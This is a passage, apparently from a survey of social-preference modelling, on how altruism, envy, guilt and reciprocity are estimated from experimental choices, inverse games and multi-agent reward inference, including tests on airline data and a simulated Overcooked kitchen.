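Adding up the terms gives ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2 for both, so they make the same choices in every two-person menu. When utility is linear in payoffs, we can observe only two weights, which is too few to determine altruism, envy and guilt separately. Stanley and colleagues compared 476 formulas and preferred one with separate terms for all three, plus an exponent on payoffs. Their separation of altruism from envy and guilt depends on the curvature that the exponent adds, so it is only as reliable as the assumed curve. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting two-person choices, but it does matter for a machine that is supposed to satisfy people's altruism without indulging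 their envy.

### Social utility as matching what others do

William Brock and Steven Durlauf use "social utility" in a different sense in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). They mean the gain from doing what others do, which need not involve any concern for others' welfare. They divide the utility of a yes-or-no choice into a private part, a social part and a random shock. In a simple version, the social part increases the advantage of "yes" by

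J × (expected share choosing yes − expected share choosing no).

Suppose people are deciding whether to cycle to work, have no private preference, and follow the logit rule with k = 1 and J = 3. If everyone expects 93% to cycle, the advantage of cycling is 3 × 0.86 = 2.58, and 93% do cycle. If everyone expects 7% to cycle, 7% do. The same utility function can therefore produce a town where most people cycle or one where few do. An even split is also self-consistent but unstable, because any small change in expectations pushes the town towards one of the other two outcomes.

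Someone might take the equal split in the $10 menu because they think most people do. Telling them that most people keep the $10 would change their choice, but it wouldn't affect someone who simply cares how much money the stranger gets.

It is hard to measure this kind of influence from ordinary data. Charles Manski explained one reason in 1993 and called it the reflection problem, since a person and their mirror image also move together. Suppose people's gifts to charity depend on their own income, and those with richer colleagues give more. Two explanations fit equally well:

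- People give 1% of their own income plus half of the average gift in their office.
- People give 1% of their own income plus 1% of the average income in their office, and ignore each other's gifts.

Under the first explanation, the average gift is 2% of average income, and half of that is 1% of average income. Both explanations therefore predict the same gift from every person in every office. The difference still matters to anyone planning a campaign, because directly persuading everyone to give $100 more raises the average gift by $200 if people copy each other and by $100 if they don't. Manski also pointed out that colleagues may behave alike because something affects them all, such as a boss who encourages giving.

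Brock and Durlauf showed that yes-or-no choices can avoid the reflection problem, because the logit curve bends and so the average choice isn't a fixed multiple of average income. But the estimate then depends on having the right curve, and unseen influences like the boss can still distort the estimate. Data on friendships may help, because the income of a friend's friend can affect someone's gift through the friend without affecting it directly.

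### More than two people

Linear altruism extends easily to a group, with a weight for each person, but the analyst has to choose between adding the others' payoffs and averaging them. With w = 0.57, giving a dollar to each of 100 strangers is worth $57 to the chooser if the analyst adds the payoffs, and 57 cents if the analyst averages them. Andreoni and Miller assumed an average when they used their estimates to predict contributions to group projects.

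Fehr and Schmidt also use averages. They compare the chooser with every other person, then multiply the average shortfall by α and the average lead by β. Inequality among the others doesn't matter in itself. This version explains why envious people may act selfishly in a market. Suppose someone offers $3 out of $100 to two people, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both accept. If one of them rejects the offer and the other accepts, the one who rejects gets nothing while the others have $97 and $3, which is worth −50α to the one who rejects. Someone who expects the other to accept therefore does better by accepting, because winning the toss is worth 3 − 47α − 1.5β, which is better than −50α however large α is.

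Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a simpler comparison in 2000, in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total, but not about how the rest is split among the others. Charness and Rabin tested this by offering people a choice between 600 for themselves with unequal payoffs averaging 600 for two others, and 575 for everyone. They found that 54% chose 575 for everyone. Bolton and Ockenfels' formula cannot explain that choice, because taking 575 lowers the chooser's payoff without changing their share.

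For groups, Charness and Rabin use

utility = (1 − λ)x + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff],

where λ is the weight on the common good and δ is the priority given to the worst off. With two people, λ = δ = 0.5 gives ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. That adds another possible motive for the two people above who make identical choices. To include reciprocity, they give each person a demerit score between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight others put on that person's payoff.

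Concern for the worst off differs from a preference for equality. *Matthew's Lectures* (2022), a set of slides on social preferences, contrasts maximising the lowest payoff with minimising the squared gaps between each payoff and the average. Only someone minimising the gaps would make one person poorer when nobody gains.

The 2013 Kantian formula covers pairs. Alger and Weibull extended it to groups in 2016 by having each person imagine that a random selection of the others acts the same way he or she does.

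### Payoffs that arrive over time

In a sequential task, the analyst can apply a social formula to each step's payoffs or to the totals at the end. With linear altruism, both methods give the same result, because the discounted sum of x + wy is the discounted sum of x plus w times the discounted sum of y. Linear altruism is therefore convenient for Markov games, in which several agents act in a shared environment.

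With inequity aversion, it can matter a great deal whether the agent compares payoffs at each step or compares totals. Suppose two people take turns receiving $10 a day, and one of them has α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Ignoring discounting, if this person compares payoffs each day, a day when they receive the money is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and a day when the other person does is worth 0 − 5 = −5, for a total of 2 over two days. Getting $5 each every day would be worth 10 over the same period. If they compare totals instead, both arrangements are worth 10. An agent that compares step by step will therefore prefer the daily split to taking turns, even though both people end up with the same amount either way. Comparing totals avoids this, but the agent's state then has to include what everyone has received so far. The same choice arises with the social-welfare and constant-elasticity formulas. One compromise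 is to compare running totals in which older payoffs gradually count for less.

Reciprocity requires the state to include who did what to whom. The Kantian formula requires even more information, because π(mine, mine) is the payoff a strategy would get against itself. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player cooperates or defects and the other responds after seeing that choice. Each player is equally likely to have either role, so a strategy must specify what to do when moving first, after the other has cooperated, and after the other has defected.

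Suppose each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cooperates when moving first but always defects when moving second would average 4.5 against a copy of themselves, getting 0 in the first role and 9 in the second. Cooperating when moving first and returning cooperation when moving second would give 6 in both roles, so a player with κ = 1 prefers that strategy. To estimate κ, an observer therefore has to learn or assume what a player would have done in situations that never arose.

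## What do people's choices show about their concern for others?

In experiments with real money, most people will give up something for a stranger if it costs them little enough. Fehr and Charness conclude from their review that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. The strength of these preferences is harder to determine because it varies with the cost of helping and the other options available.

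### Testing for a social term

A formula with an altruism weight always fits a set of choices at least as well as the same formula without one, since the analyst can set the weight to zero. A better fit alone is therefore no evidence of altruism.

In both of the $10 menus used earlier, the person can keep $10 or take $7, but taking $7 gives the stranger $7 in one menu and $3 in the other. A selfish person doesn't care about that difference, so a selfish model has to predict the same behaviour in both. As before, the person takes the $7 in 73 of 100 rounds of the first menu and 22 of 100 rounds of the second. A selfish model fits these choices best by predicting 47.5% for both menus, which gives a log-likelihood of −138.4. A model with an altruism weight matches both rates and raises the log-likelihood to −111.0.

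Analysts then charge the larger model for its extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = number of parameters × log(number of choices) − 2 × log-likelihood,

and lower scores are better. The selfish model, with only the precision k to fit, scores 282.1. The altruistic model has two parameters and scores 232.6. A gap of 10 usually counts as decisive, so the altruism weight is well worth its penalty here. The Akaike information criterion charges 2 per parameter instead, which is more lenient when there are more than seven choices.

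Stanley and colleagues used the BIC to compare their 476 formulas on 6,880 responses from 73 students. A selfish formula scored 6,557, adding an altruism weight lowered this to 5,882, and the best formula scored 5,113. These gaps are large mostly because there were so many responses. On average (geometric mean), the selfish formula gave the students' actual responses a probability of 62%, compared with 65% with altruism and 69% for the best formula. The BIC also treats all the responses as independent, although each student supplied about 94 of them, so the scores overstate the evidence.

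Analysts can also test a model by fitting it to some choices and using it to predict others they held back. This catches formulas that have only fitted noise. But the held-back choices come from the same task, so if people give because they think the experimenter expects it, a term for concern for others will predict their held-back gifts too. Predicting what the same people do in a different game is harder and more informative.

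### Are gifts consistent with any utility function?

Andreoni and Miller first asked the more basic question of whether people's gifts could come from any utility function at all. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and a stranger. Most students faced eight such problems and 34 faced eleven, with tokens worth different amounts each time.

Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth one point to whoever gets it, and gives away 40. The student could have kept 35 and given away 15, with 10 tokens to spare, so they seem to prefer (20, 40) to (35, 15), where the first number is the student's payoff and the second is the other person's. Next the student has 40 tokens, each worth one point if kept and three if given away, and gives away 5. This produces (35, 15), although keeping 20 and giving away 14 would have produced (20, 42). The two choices are inconsistent, because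 no utility function that rises with both payoffs can explain them both.

Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves in this way, and only 3 did so seriously. Andreoni and Miller calculated that 78% of people choosing at random would have contradicted themselves over eight problems, and 95% over eleven, so the test was fairly demanding. Passing it doesn't reveal a student's motive, though, because someone who always gave away a quarter of their tokens out of habit would also pass.

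The choices of 43% of the students matched one of three simple rules exactly: keep everything, equalise the payoffs, or maximise the total. Andreoni and Miller assigned the others to the nearest rule and estimated a constant-elasticity formula for each group. The table shows what the rules and estimates imply for someone with $10 to divide.

| Student's choices | Share of students | Gift if each dollar given is worth $1 | Gift if each dollar given is worth $2 |
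|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly selfish | 23% | $0 | $0 |
| Nearly selfish | 24% | $0.47 | $1.33 |
| Exactly equal payoffs | 14% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| Nearly equal payoffs | 16% | $3.84 | $3.43 |
| Exactly the highest total | 6% | Any amount | $10 |
| Nearly the highest total | 16% | $2.83 | $6.16 |

When giving becomes cheaper, some generous students give less and others give much more. A single average weight would hide this.

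Andreoni and Miller also used their estimates to predict how often a different group of people had cooperated in an earlier experiment, which consisted of 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. They predicted that 6% to 22% of choices would be cooperative, and 20% were. This is encouraging, but the range is so wide that the prediction would have been hard to get wrong.

### Three types of people

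Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, tested predictions on the same people, 174 students in Zurich who came to two sessions three months apart. In each session, the students made 117 choices between two divisions of money. In 39 they simply chose, and in the other 78 they said what they would do if the other player had first treated them kindly or unkindly. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 students whose choices were too erratic to analyse.

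The researchers used Charness and Rabin's formula, which has one weight for being ahead and another for being behind, and added terms for kindness and unkindness. When they fitted one set of weights to everybody, the average person would pay about 33 cents to give someone else a dollar when ahead and about 10 cents when behind, so the altruism weight w is 0.33 when ahead and 0.10 when behind. But at some prices, up to 20% of students paid to make the other person poorer, which someone with these average weights would do only by mistake.

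Bruhin and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a few types with different weights. The probability of a person's choices is then

(share of type 1) × (probability of the choices for type 1) + (share of type 2) × (probability for type 2) + …

Maximising this over everyone gives the weights and the share of each type together. The analyst can then use Bayes' rule to infer each person's probable type. The analyst doesn't have to assume in advance that a particular type exists, such as a selfish one, but does have to choose the number of types. Bruhin and colleagues chose three because this sorted people most cleanly. With two or four types, the estimates also changed significantly between the sessions.

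| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | About 40% | Pay 86 cents to give $1 | Pay 19 cents to give $1 |
| Moderate altruists | About 50% | Pay 15 cents to give $1 | Pay 7 cents to give $1 |
| Behindness-averse | About 10% | Roughly selfish | Pay 78 cents to take away $1 |

In the original $10 menu, giving the stranger a dollar costs about 43 cents. At that price, these estimates imply that strong altruists would usually split equally and the other types would usually keep the $10.

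Kindness made a difference mainly to strong altruists, who when ahead would pay 159 cents instead of 86 if the other person had been kind to them. But the estimates for returning kindness were the least stable between sessions. Three months later, 76% of people were classified as the same type, but only 57% of those in the behindness-averse group in the second session had belonged to it in the first.

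### Is anyone purely selfish?

Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type in Zurich, although they showed with simulated data that their method would have found one. Andreoni and Miller, by contrast, classified 23% of their students as exactly selfish, and some later studies classified about half of participants that way.

Prices may explain much of this disagreement. In Andreoni and Miller's problems, giving someone a dollar never cost less than 25 cents, and for most students never less than 33. A moderate altruist who would pay at most 15 cents would have kept everything and looked selfish. The prices in Zurich were low enough to detect such people. Whether someone willing to pay 15 cents on the dollar should count as selfish is partly a matter of taste. In later work, Fehr and co-authors still found a "predominantly selfish" type, along with an altruistic and an inequality-averse one,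 in four separate data sets.

### Predicting other games

In their second session, Bruhin and colleagues also had students play ten trust games. If the first player trusted the second, the second could keep 1,200 points and leave the first with nothing, or give up some points so that the first got 900. The number of points the second player had to give up rose from 0 to 900 over the ten games. Age, gender, income, personality and similar traits explained 5.9% of the variation in who was trustworthy and when. Adding predictions based on each student's type raised this to 34.9%. In two games where students could reward or punish someone for an earlier choice, adding these predictions raised the figure from 3.5% to 26.7%.

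Part of the improvement was easy to achieve, because almost any model that includes the cost can predict that people become less trustworthy as it rises. A student's age and personality can't predict this change because they are the same in all ten trust games. A comparison with a selfish but error-prone chooser would have tested the social terms better.

Some predictions were also systematically wrong. The model predicted that behindness-averse students would be trustworthy only by accident, but when the cost was low or moderate they were about as trustworthy as the moderate altruists. It predicted that neither kind of altruist would punish anyone, yet both punished players who had taken 900 and left them 300 when both players could have had 600. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games than in the ones they used for estimation. If so, a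 weight for reciprocity estimated from one game may be too small or too large for another.

Separate weights estimated for each of the 160 students predicted slightly less well than the three types. Combining the two raised the explained variation only to 37.4% in the trust games and 30.2% in the others. Even with 117 choices per person, the individual estimates apparently contain a lot of noise, which the types average out.

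### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's numbers

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper on inequity aversion did not estimate envy and guilt person by person. It used a distribution chosen to match earlier ultimatum games:

| Envy (α) | Share of people | Rejects offers out of $10 below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Accepts anything |
| 0.5 | 30% | $2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | $4.44 |

For guilt, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β was 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%.

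Rejected offers give a reasonable idea of α, because a person with envy α rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). Offers are less informative about β. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, and a proposer with a lower β offers the least the other person will accept. If proposers know this minimum, those with β = 0 and β = 0.25 make the same offer.

In 2010, Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued that the ultimatum data did not justify the numbers in this calibration, and that Fehr and Schmidt had applied them selectively to other games. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism. They defended the calibration as a way to check whether one plausible distribution could account for behaviour in several games, not as a precise measurement.

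Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. Their average for α (envy) is 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.64, and their average for β (guilt) is 0.33, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.40. Fehr and Schmidt's earlier distribution implies a similar average for guilt (0.32), but its average for envy (0.85) is nearly twice as high.

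This may be because they relied on ultimatum games. Nunnari and Pozzi found that α tends to be larger in games where players respond to each other than in one-person choices, as we would expect if some apparent envy is really revenge. β tends to be smaller in those games.

The estimates behind these averages also vary widely. About 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative, and half were below 0.12. Envy was stronger than guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions suggest, in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates. Nunnari and Pozzi also found a jump in the number of results that just reached statistical significance, which can be a sign of selective reporting. Other checks did not support this explanation. When they corrected for selective reporting anyway, the averages became 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β. Both were still clearly positive, but it isn't clear which is larger.

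Some of what looks like envy or guilt might also be Kantian morality. Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger (2024) estimated the weights on all three from 112 people who played prisoner's dilemma, trust and ultimatum games and also said what they expected others to do. The pooled estimates were 0.16 for envy (α), 0.24 for guilt (β) and 0.10 for Kantian morality (κ). The envy and guilt estimates are well below Nunnari and Pozzi's averages, though the games and participants also differed.

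A κ of 0.10 is small but can still change a decision. In the coin-toss version of the $10 menu, Kantian morality reduces the average cost of splitting equally from $1.50 to $1.15. Avoiding guilt is worth 0.24 × $5 = $1.20, so someone with these weights is almost indifferent.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann raised a different objection in 2011. They measured each person's α in an ultimatum game and β in a modified dictator game, then tried to predict what the same person would do in a prisoner's dilemma and a group project. Inequity aversion predicted the overall pattern of behaviour fairly well but was much worse at predicting what each individual would do. A model could get the overall pattern right while being wrong about individuals if its errors about different people cancel out.

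One reply is that a single rejection threshold is a noisy measure of a person. Bruhin and colleagues' types, which came from many choices by many similar people, did predict individual behaviour in other games. Noise probably explains some of Blanco and colleagues' result, but it can't explain all of it, because noise would not make the behindness-averse students in Zurich trustworthy as a group.

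A model that gets the totals right may be enough for someone designing a market or a tax, but not for a machine that has to act for one particular person.

### People's choices and their guesses about others

Stanley and colleagues' estimates need careful reading because their students did two jobs. Sometimes they chose between two divisions of points, and sometimes they predicted what another student would choose. The paper's introduction states that participants valued their own payoffs about three times as much as other people's, and that about 27% had negative altruism, or spite. Its detailed results are quite different:

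| | Students' own choices | Initial beliefs about others |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Weight on the other's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The three-to-one ratio matches students' beliefs about others, not their own choices. In their own choices, 51% of students showed negative altruism. The average ratio was about nine to one among the 30 students who put positive weight on both payoffs, a group that excludes everyone with negative altruism.

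Even nine to one is a misleading measure of selfishness, because guilt also makes students more generous when they are ahead. If we ignore the formula's exponents, the average weights imply that a student who is ahead would give up about 0.7 points, or (0.05 + 0.26) / (0.68 − 0.26), for someone else to gain one. A student who is behind would give up about 0.05. By this rough calculation, the students were more generous when ahead than the average student in Zurich, even though their altruism weight was close to zero.

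The students also seem to have misjudged each other. They expected others to feel envy and no guilt, but their own choices showed guilt and hardly any envy. The correlation between a student's own altruism and the altruism they expected of others was only 0.03, so they did not simply assume that others were like themselves. An analyst who estimated social preferences from these predictions would therefore have measured the students' beliefs about each other instead of their preferences.

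The exact numbers may be unreliable. The students received course credit, not money, so being generous meant giving up only points. They had eight seconds for each decision. They also knew that they might meet the same person again, so some apparent spite could have been punishment for an earlier choice, and some generosity could have been meant to encourage generosity in return. Stanley and colleagues also picked their best formula by its fit to choices and predictions together, so it partly reflects how students thought others would behave.

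### Changing the menu

All these estimates assume that people care about payoffs and not about how the experimenter presents the choice, but there is good evidence that presentation matters. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% of their tokens when giving a token cost them what it was worth to the other person. Andreoni and Miller mention two other experiments in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what, and the average gifts there were 9% and 15%. Some ordinary giving probably comes from a wish to look generous.

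Payoff-based formulas are hardest to reconcile with how dictators behave when they can take money as well as give it. In a 2007 experiment by the economist John List, about 70% of dictators gave something when they could only give. That share fell to about a third when they could also take a dollar from the other person, and to about one in ten when they could take up to $5. Under the formulas for social utility described earlier, someone whose favourite option is to give $1 should still give $1 when taking is allowed, because taking moves them further from the division they like best.

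One reply is that keeping everything is the meanest choice in the standard game but looks quite decent when the dictator could also steal. People may care about where their choice falls on the scale from mean to generous, and an analyst could add this to the utility function. Andreoni and Miller allow for something similar, since they expect preferences to be consistent within a setting but to shift with things like anonymity and framing. Many dictators also leave the other person money they could have taken, so concern for others doesn't vanish when taking is possible. But a weight estimated only from games about giving will overstate how much people give when they can also take.

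People's choices also depend on whether an exactly equal split is available. Bruhin and colleagues cite an ultimatum experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller in which 71% of proposers chose (10, 10) over (17, 3). When (9, 11) replaced the equal split, only 33% chose it over (17, 3). Such a small change should barely affect the choices of someone with a smooth utility function. Inequity aversion can explain some of the drop, because (9, 11) gives the proposer less than the responder.

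None of the types found among the Zurich students disliked both being ahead and being behind. This might be because the students were never offered an equal split, though their age and education could also be responsible. Bruhin and colleagues point to a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, in which roughly two thirds disliked both.

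## How can concern for others be told apart from strategy and belief?

When the other person also has a choice to make, someone may look generous for reasons that have nothing to do with generosity. Take the earlier project, to which two people can each contribute $2 and which pays each of them $5 if both contribute. Someone with altruism weight w who expects the other to contribute with probability q gains

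5q − 2 + w × 5q = 5q(1 + w) − 2

by contributing. A selfish person who expects the other to contribute 60% of the time gains 1. So does someone with w = 0.5 who expects only 40%. With k = 1, both of them contribute 73% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell kindness from optimism. The optimism may also be mistaken. And if the two people will meet again, a selfish person may contribute today to keep the other contributing tomorrow.

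### Quantal response equilibrium

An observer who doesn't know people's beliefs can assume that those beliefs are correct. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this assumption into a model of noisy choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds to how the others actually behave, using a noisy choice rule such as the logit rule. As the noise shrinks, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

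For two selfish people with k = 1, the equilibrium chance of contributing, p, solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5p − 2))),

which gives 94%. Someone who expects a 94% chance of a contribution gains 2.68 by contributing, and a gain of 2.68 makes them contribute 94% of the time.

An inverse game works backwards from play to utilities. The observer replaces q with the partner's actual frequency and solves

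k(5q(1 + w) − 2) = log-odds of contributing.

Suppose both people contribute 73% of the time. With k = 1, the solution is w = −0.18. They seem slightly spiteful, because selfish people would contribute more often. But if each of them wrongly expected the other to contribute only 60% of the time, they are selfish, and the inverse game gives a negative w only because their expectations were too pessimistic.

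*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for larger games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n actions, the log-odds of their actions give m + n − 2 linear equations in the payoffs. With 10 actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 payoffs, so the observer has to assume that a few weights on known features determine all the payoffs. The observer can then identify the weights from play if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights.

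Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the general model, without the logit rule, can fit any behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the random shocks. A good fit is therefore not evidence that people are in a quantal response equilibrium, and much of the information in an inverse game comes from the assumed choice rule.

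### Experiments that separate kindness from belief

Experimenters can ask people what they expect others to do, as van Leeuwen and Alger did when they estimated Kantian morality. If both people in the project say the other has a 60% chance of contributing, the estimate of w rises from −0.18 to 0. But someone who has just contributed may exaggerate the other's chance of contributing to avoid looking foolish.

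Another remedy is to fix the partner's behaviour and disclose it. Suppose a computer contributes 60% of the time, whatever the person does, and the person knows this. The observer then knows q, and the person can't gain by encouraging future contributions. The computer's earnings have to go to a real participant so that the person's choices can still benefit someone else.

Experimenters can also vary the payoffs. Let a contribution cost c, and let a successful project pay the person a and the partner b. The gain from contributing is then qa + wqb − c, and each kind of change has a different effect on the log-odds:

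| Change | Effect on log-odds | With k = 1, q = 0.6, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises by $1 | −k | −1 |
| Own payment rises by $1 | +kq | +0.6 |
| Partner's payment rises by $1 | +kqw | +0.3 |

Dividing the last effect by the one above it gives w, and comparing the effects of the person's own payment and the cost gives q. This works only if the person's expectations stay the same, for example because the partner had to decide before anyone knew the amounts.

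In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) used this idea to separate altruism from noise in group projects. Raising the value of a shared project makes contributing cheaper for the giver and more useful to others, so they gave each contribution an "internal" return to the giver and a separate "external" return to others. Their working paper, *Altruism and Noisy Behavior in One-Shot Public Goods Experiments*, describes ten one-off games in which people got no feedback between choices and so had little chance to learn or retaliate. Contributions generally rose with the external return, which selfish people would have ignored.

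People may also enjoy the act of giving without caring how much good it does. Anderson et al. point out that how much such people give should not depend on the number of beneficiaries, whereas how much altruists give should. They cite one experiment that supports altruism and another study that reached the opposite conclusion.

### Changing partners

In these experiments, the observer knows how much money each person receives. In many other settings, the observer doesn't know what anyone enjoys. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer each agent's own rewards and its altruism weight together, using the formula

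reward = own reward + w × average of the others' own rewards.

An agent's own reward, called its intrinsic reward, depends on the situation and on what that agent does. If every agent has w = −1, the total reward is always zero and the game is purely competitive. If both agents in a pair have w = 1, they have the same goal.

Suppose a cook, Ana, can pass plates to her partner, Ben, who delivers 80% of the plates he gets and gains 1 from each delivery. If Ana gains c from the act of passing a plate and gives Ben's gain a weight of w, her average total gain per plate is c + 0.8w. With k = 1, she passes plates 60% of the time if this total is about 0.4. She may therefore pass at this rate because she enjoys passing plates (c = 0.4, w = 0) or because she enjoys Ben's success (c = 0, w = 0.5).

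Ana is now paired with Cleo, who enjoys deliveries as much as Ben does but delivers only 20% of her plates. If Ana simply likes passing plates, she will still pass 60% of the time. If she cares about her partner's success, she will pass 52% of the time. If Cleo also delivered 80%, both explanations would again predict the same passing rate, and the observer could not use the new pairing to tell them apart.

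In this example, the observer already knows what Ben and Cleo enjoy. Without that knowledge, in a setting with 10 states and 3 actions, the observer would have to infer the two agents' 60 own rewards but would get only 40 independent numbers from their behaviour. Watching one pair therefore leaves the rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows both altruism weights. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that this ambiguity includes the shaping already familiar from single agents. If a third agent joins and the observer watches all three possible pairs, there are 90 rewards and 3 weights to infer, and the observer gets 120 numbers from behaviour.

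Having enough numbers helps only if they aren't redundant, and the rank condition checks for this. A partner's behaviour affects where an agent's actions lead, so a new partner is like a new environment for the agent. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore apply Rolland and colleagues' test for two environments to an agent's two groups. The test fails if the partners behave identically, or if they work at separate stations and never affect what happens to the agent.

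If an altruistic agent passes this test but its partners have each appeared in only one group, part of its own reward can remain ambiguous because the observer hasn't determined the partners' own rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem is that if every agent appears in two groups and passes the test, an observer can use their behaviour to recover all the altruism weights exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. In the best case, one extra agent and three groups are enough.

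To prove this, they suppose that the observer has the wrong weight for one agent and tries to keep the fit by adjusting the values of future states, the agent's own rewards or its partners' rewards. They argue that none of these adjustments can work in all the groups. But they examine the adjustments one at a time, so the proof is less convincing for combinations. The theorem also requires partners who care about something. If Ben and Cleo didn't mind what happened, Ana's concern for them would never affect what she did.

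### Tests in simulated games

Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian ways to estimate the weights and rewards. One, the equilibrium method, computes a quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how well it predicts the recorded actions. This is slow and assumes there is only one equilibrium, but the joint project can have more than one. With k = 2, two selfish people could both contribute about 2% of the time or both 99.7% of the time.

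The policy-first method estimates how each group behaves, then looks for rewards under which the logit rule would produce similar behaviour. It doesn't require an exact equilibrium, although it still treats one as the ideal. A variant instead measures how much any agent could gain by switching policies.

The main test used random games with 512 states and 5 actions, played by three of four agents at a time. Every method got 200 records of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among four. The table shows the squared error in the altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

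| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, gain from switching | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Equilibrium | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning | | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial method | | 3.313 |

The last two rows show existing methods that Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to include altruism. Both methods were given the true precision, but records from only one group. The first row shows the benefit of changing partners more fairly because the amount of data stays the same, and the error falls by a factor of about 15.

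The equilibrium method did surprisingly well with one group, since one group leaves the rewards ambiguous in theory. Its prior assumptions about the rewards presumably resolved some of the ambiguity. It was less reliable in four-player games and took about 16 times as long as the policy-first method. Both methods depended heavily on the prior. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards nearly flat, the estimates of players' own rewards were no better than random guesses.

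### Building kinder agents from unkind examples

The second test used a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. There were three cooks, two of whom worked each shift. The first wanted to deliver soup, the second wanted to cook it, and the third wanted to do both. Their true altruism weights were between −0.25 and 0, so none of them was altruistic.

Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the cooks' rewards, then replaced one cook with an AI agent that maximised

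replaced cook's estimated reward + chosen weight × partner's estimated reward.

They could set the weight anywhere from hostile to kind, including levels at which no cook had acted. They then compared how well the remaining cook did with this agent and with one built from the true rewards. The table again shows errors averaged over five runs.

| | Policy-first, three pairs | Policy-first, one pair | Marginal Q-learning | Copying |
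|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.080 | |
| Own rewards | 0.016 | 0.225 | 0.330 | |
| Partner's results | 0.025 | 0.330 | 0.450 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the AI agent affected its partner almost exactly as intended at every level of altruism. With marginal Q-learning, raising the chosen weight did not help the partner and sometimes hurt them. If an agent is wrong about what its partner enjoys, designing it to be more altruistic makes it pursue the wrong thing more vigorously. For example, if it thinks a cook loves cooking when the cook only wants to deliver soup, it may leave the cooking to them.

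### Partners who are too similar

A rank condition can hold even when the data are almost useless (Liu and Lin, 2026, *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*). If Cleo delivered 79% of her plates instead of 20%, comparing her with Ben would still identify Ana's motive in principle. But the difference between the partners would be 60 times smaller, so the observer would need about 3,600 times as much data to estimate the motive as accurately.

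Liu and Lin illustrate the problem with American Airlines and Southwest. In 2,204 observations of routes where both airlines appear, Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, which left little opportunity to see how its presence affects American's choices. Even the best-measured effect that depended on the rival had a confidence interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. By their rough calculation, narrowing the interval to the width of that range would take about 35 times as much data.

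More partners may also be necessary if a player's payoff depends directly on what the partner does. Liu and Lin prove that if this dependence can take any form and the partner has two possible actions, the observer needs at least three partner policies and two sets of transition probabilities. Villin and Dimitrakakis need only two groups per agent partly because they rule out this direct dependence. They suggest including such effects in the state instead.

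### When the precision is unknown

Liao and colleagues assume the observer knows the precision k. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate k along with the payoffs in the same competitive games. As with a single chooser, the observer can infer only k times the payoffs from play, so Virk and colleagues fix the overall size of the payoff weights. They can then calculate k from the log-odds if the equations are independent and the players don't choose completely at random.

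In simulations with 10,000 observations, Virk and colleagues' method had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for Liao and colleagues' method with the correct precision. The error of Liao and colleagues' method rose to 0.50 with twice the true precision and 1.04 with half, almost exactly as one would expect from halving or doubling every payoff. Virk and colleagues' method does well here because they give it the true size of the payoff weights, which takes the place of knowing k. With the wrong size, it still recovers the relative weights.

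An altruism weight w measures how much a player values the other player's payoff y relative to their own payoff x, so their utility is x + wy. Competitive games are a poor way to measure it. If one player loses whatever the other gains, then y = −x and the utility becomes x − wx = (1 − w)x. A player with w = 0.5 therefore behaves exactly like a selfish player with half the precision. To distinguish them, the observer needs games in which both players can gain together.

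### Mistaken beliefs about what others want

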